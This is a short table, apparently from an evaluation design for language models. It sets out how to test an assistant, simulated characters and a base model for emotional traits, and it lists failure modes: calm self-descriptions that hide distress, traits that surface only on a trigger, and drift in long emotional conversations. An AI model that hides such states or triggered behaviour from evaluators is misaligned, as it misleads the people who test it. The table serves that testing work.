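| Assistant | Inventory and behaviour on the released product, in several settings, with rude and distressed users and tasks that fail | A calm self-description hides distress on hard tasks, a trait that needs a trigger, or drift in long emotional conversations |
| Set of characters | Many characters with outside ratings, including anxious and unpleasant ones; a check that the model is playing them; behaviour as well as answers | A low average hides a few volatile characters, or simulated patients are too calm and make a product tested on them look safe |
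| Base model | Base and post-trained versions on identical text, in several kinds of document, with the same characters | Calm speakers in one kind of document hide anxious ones in another, or later training adds a trait that the base model didn't have |
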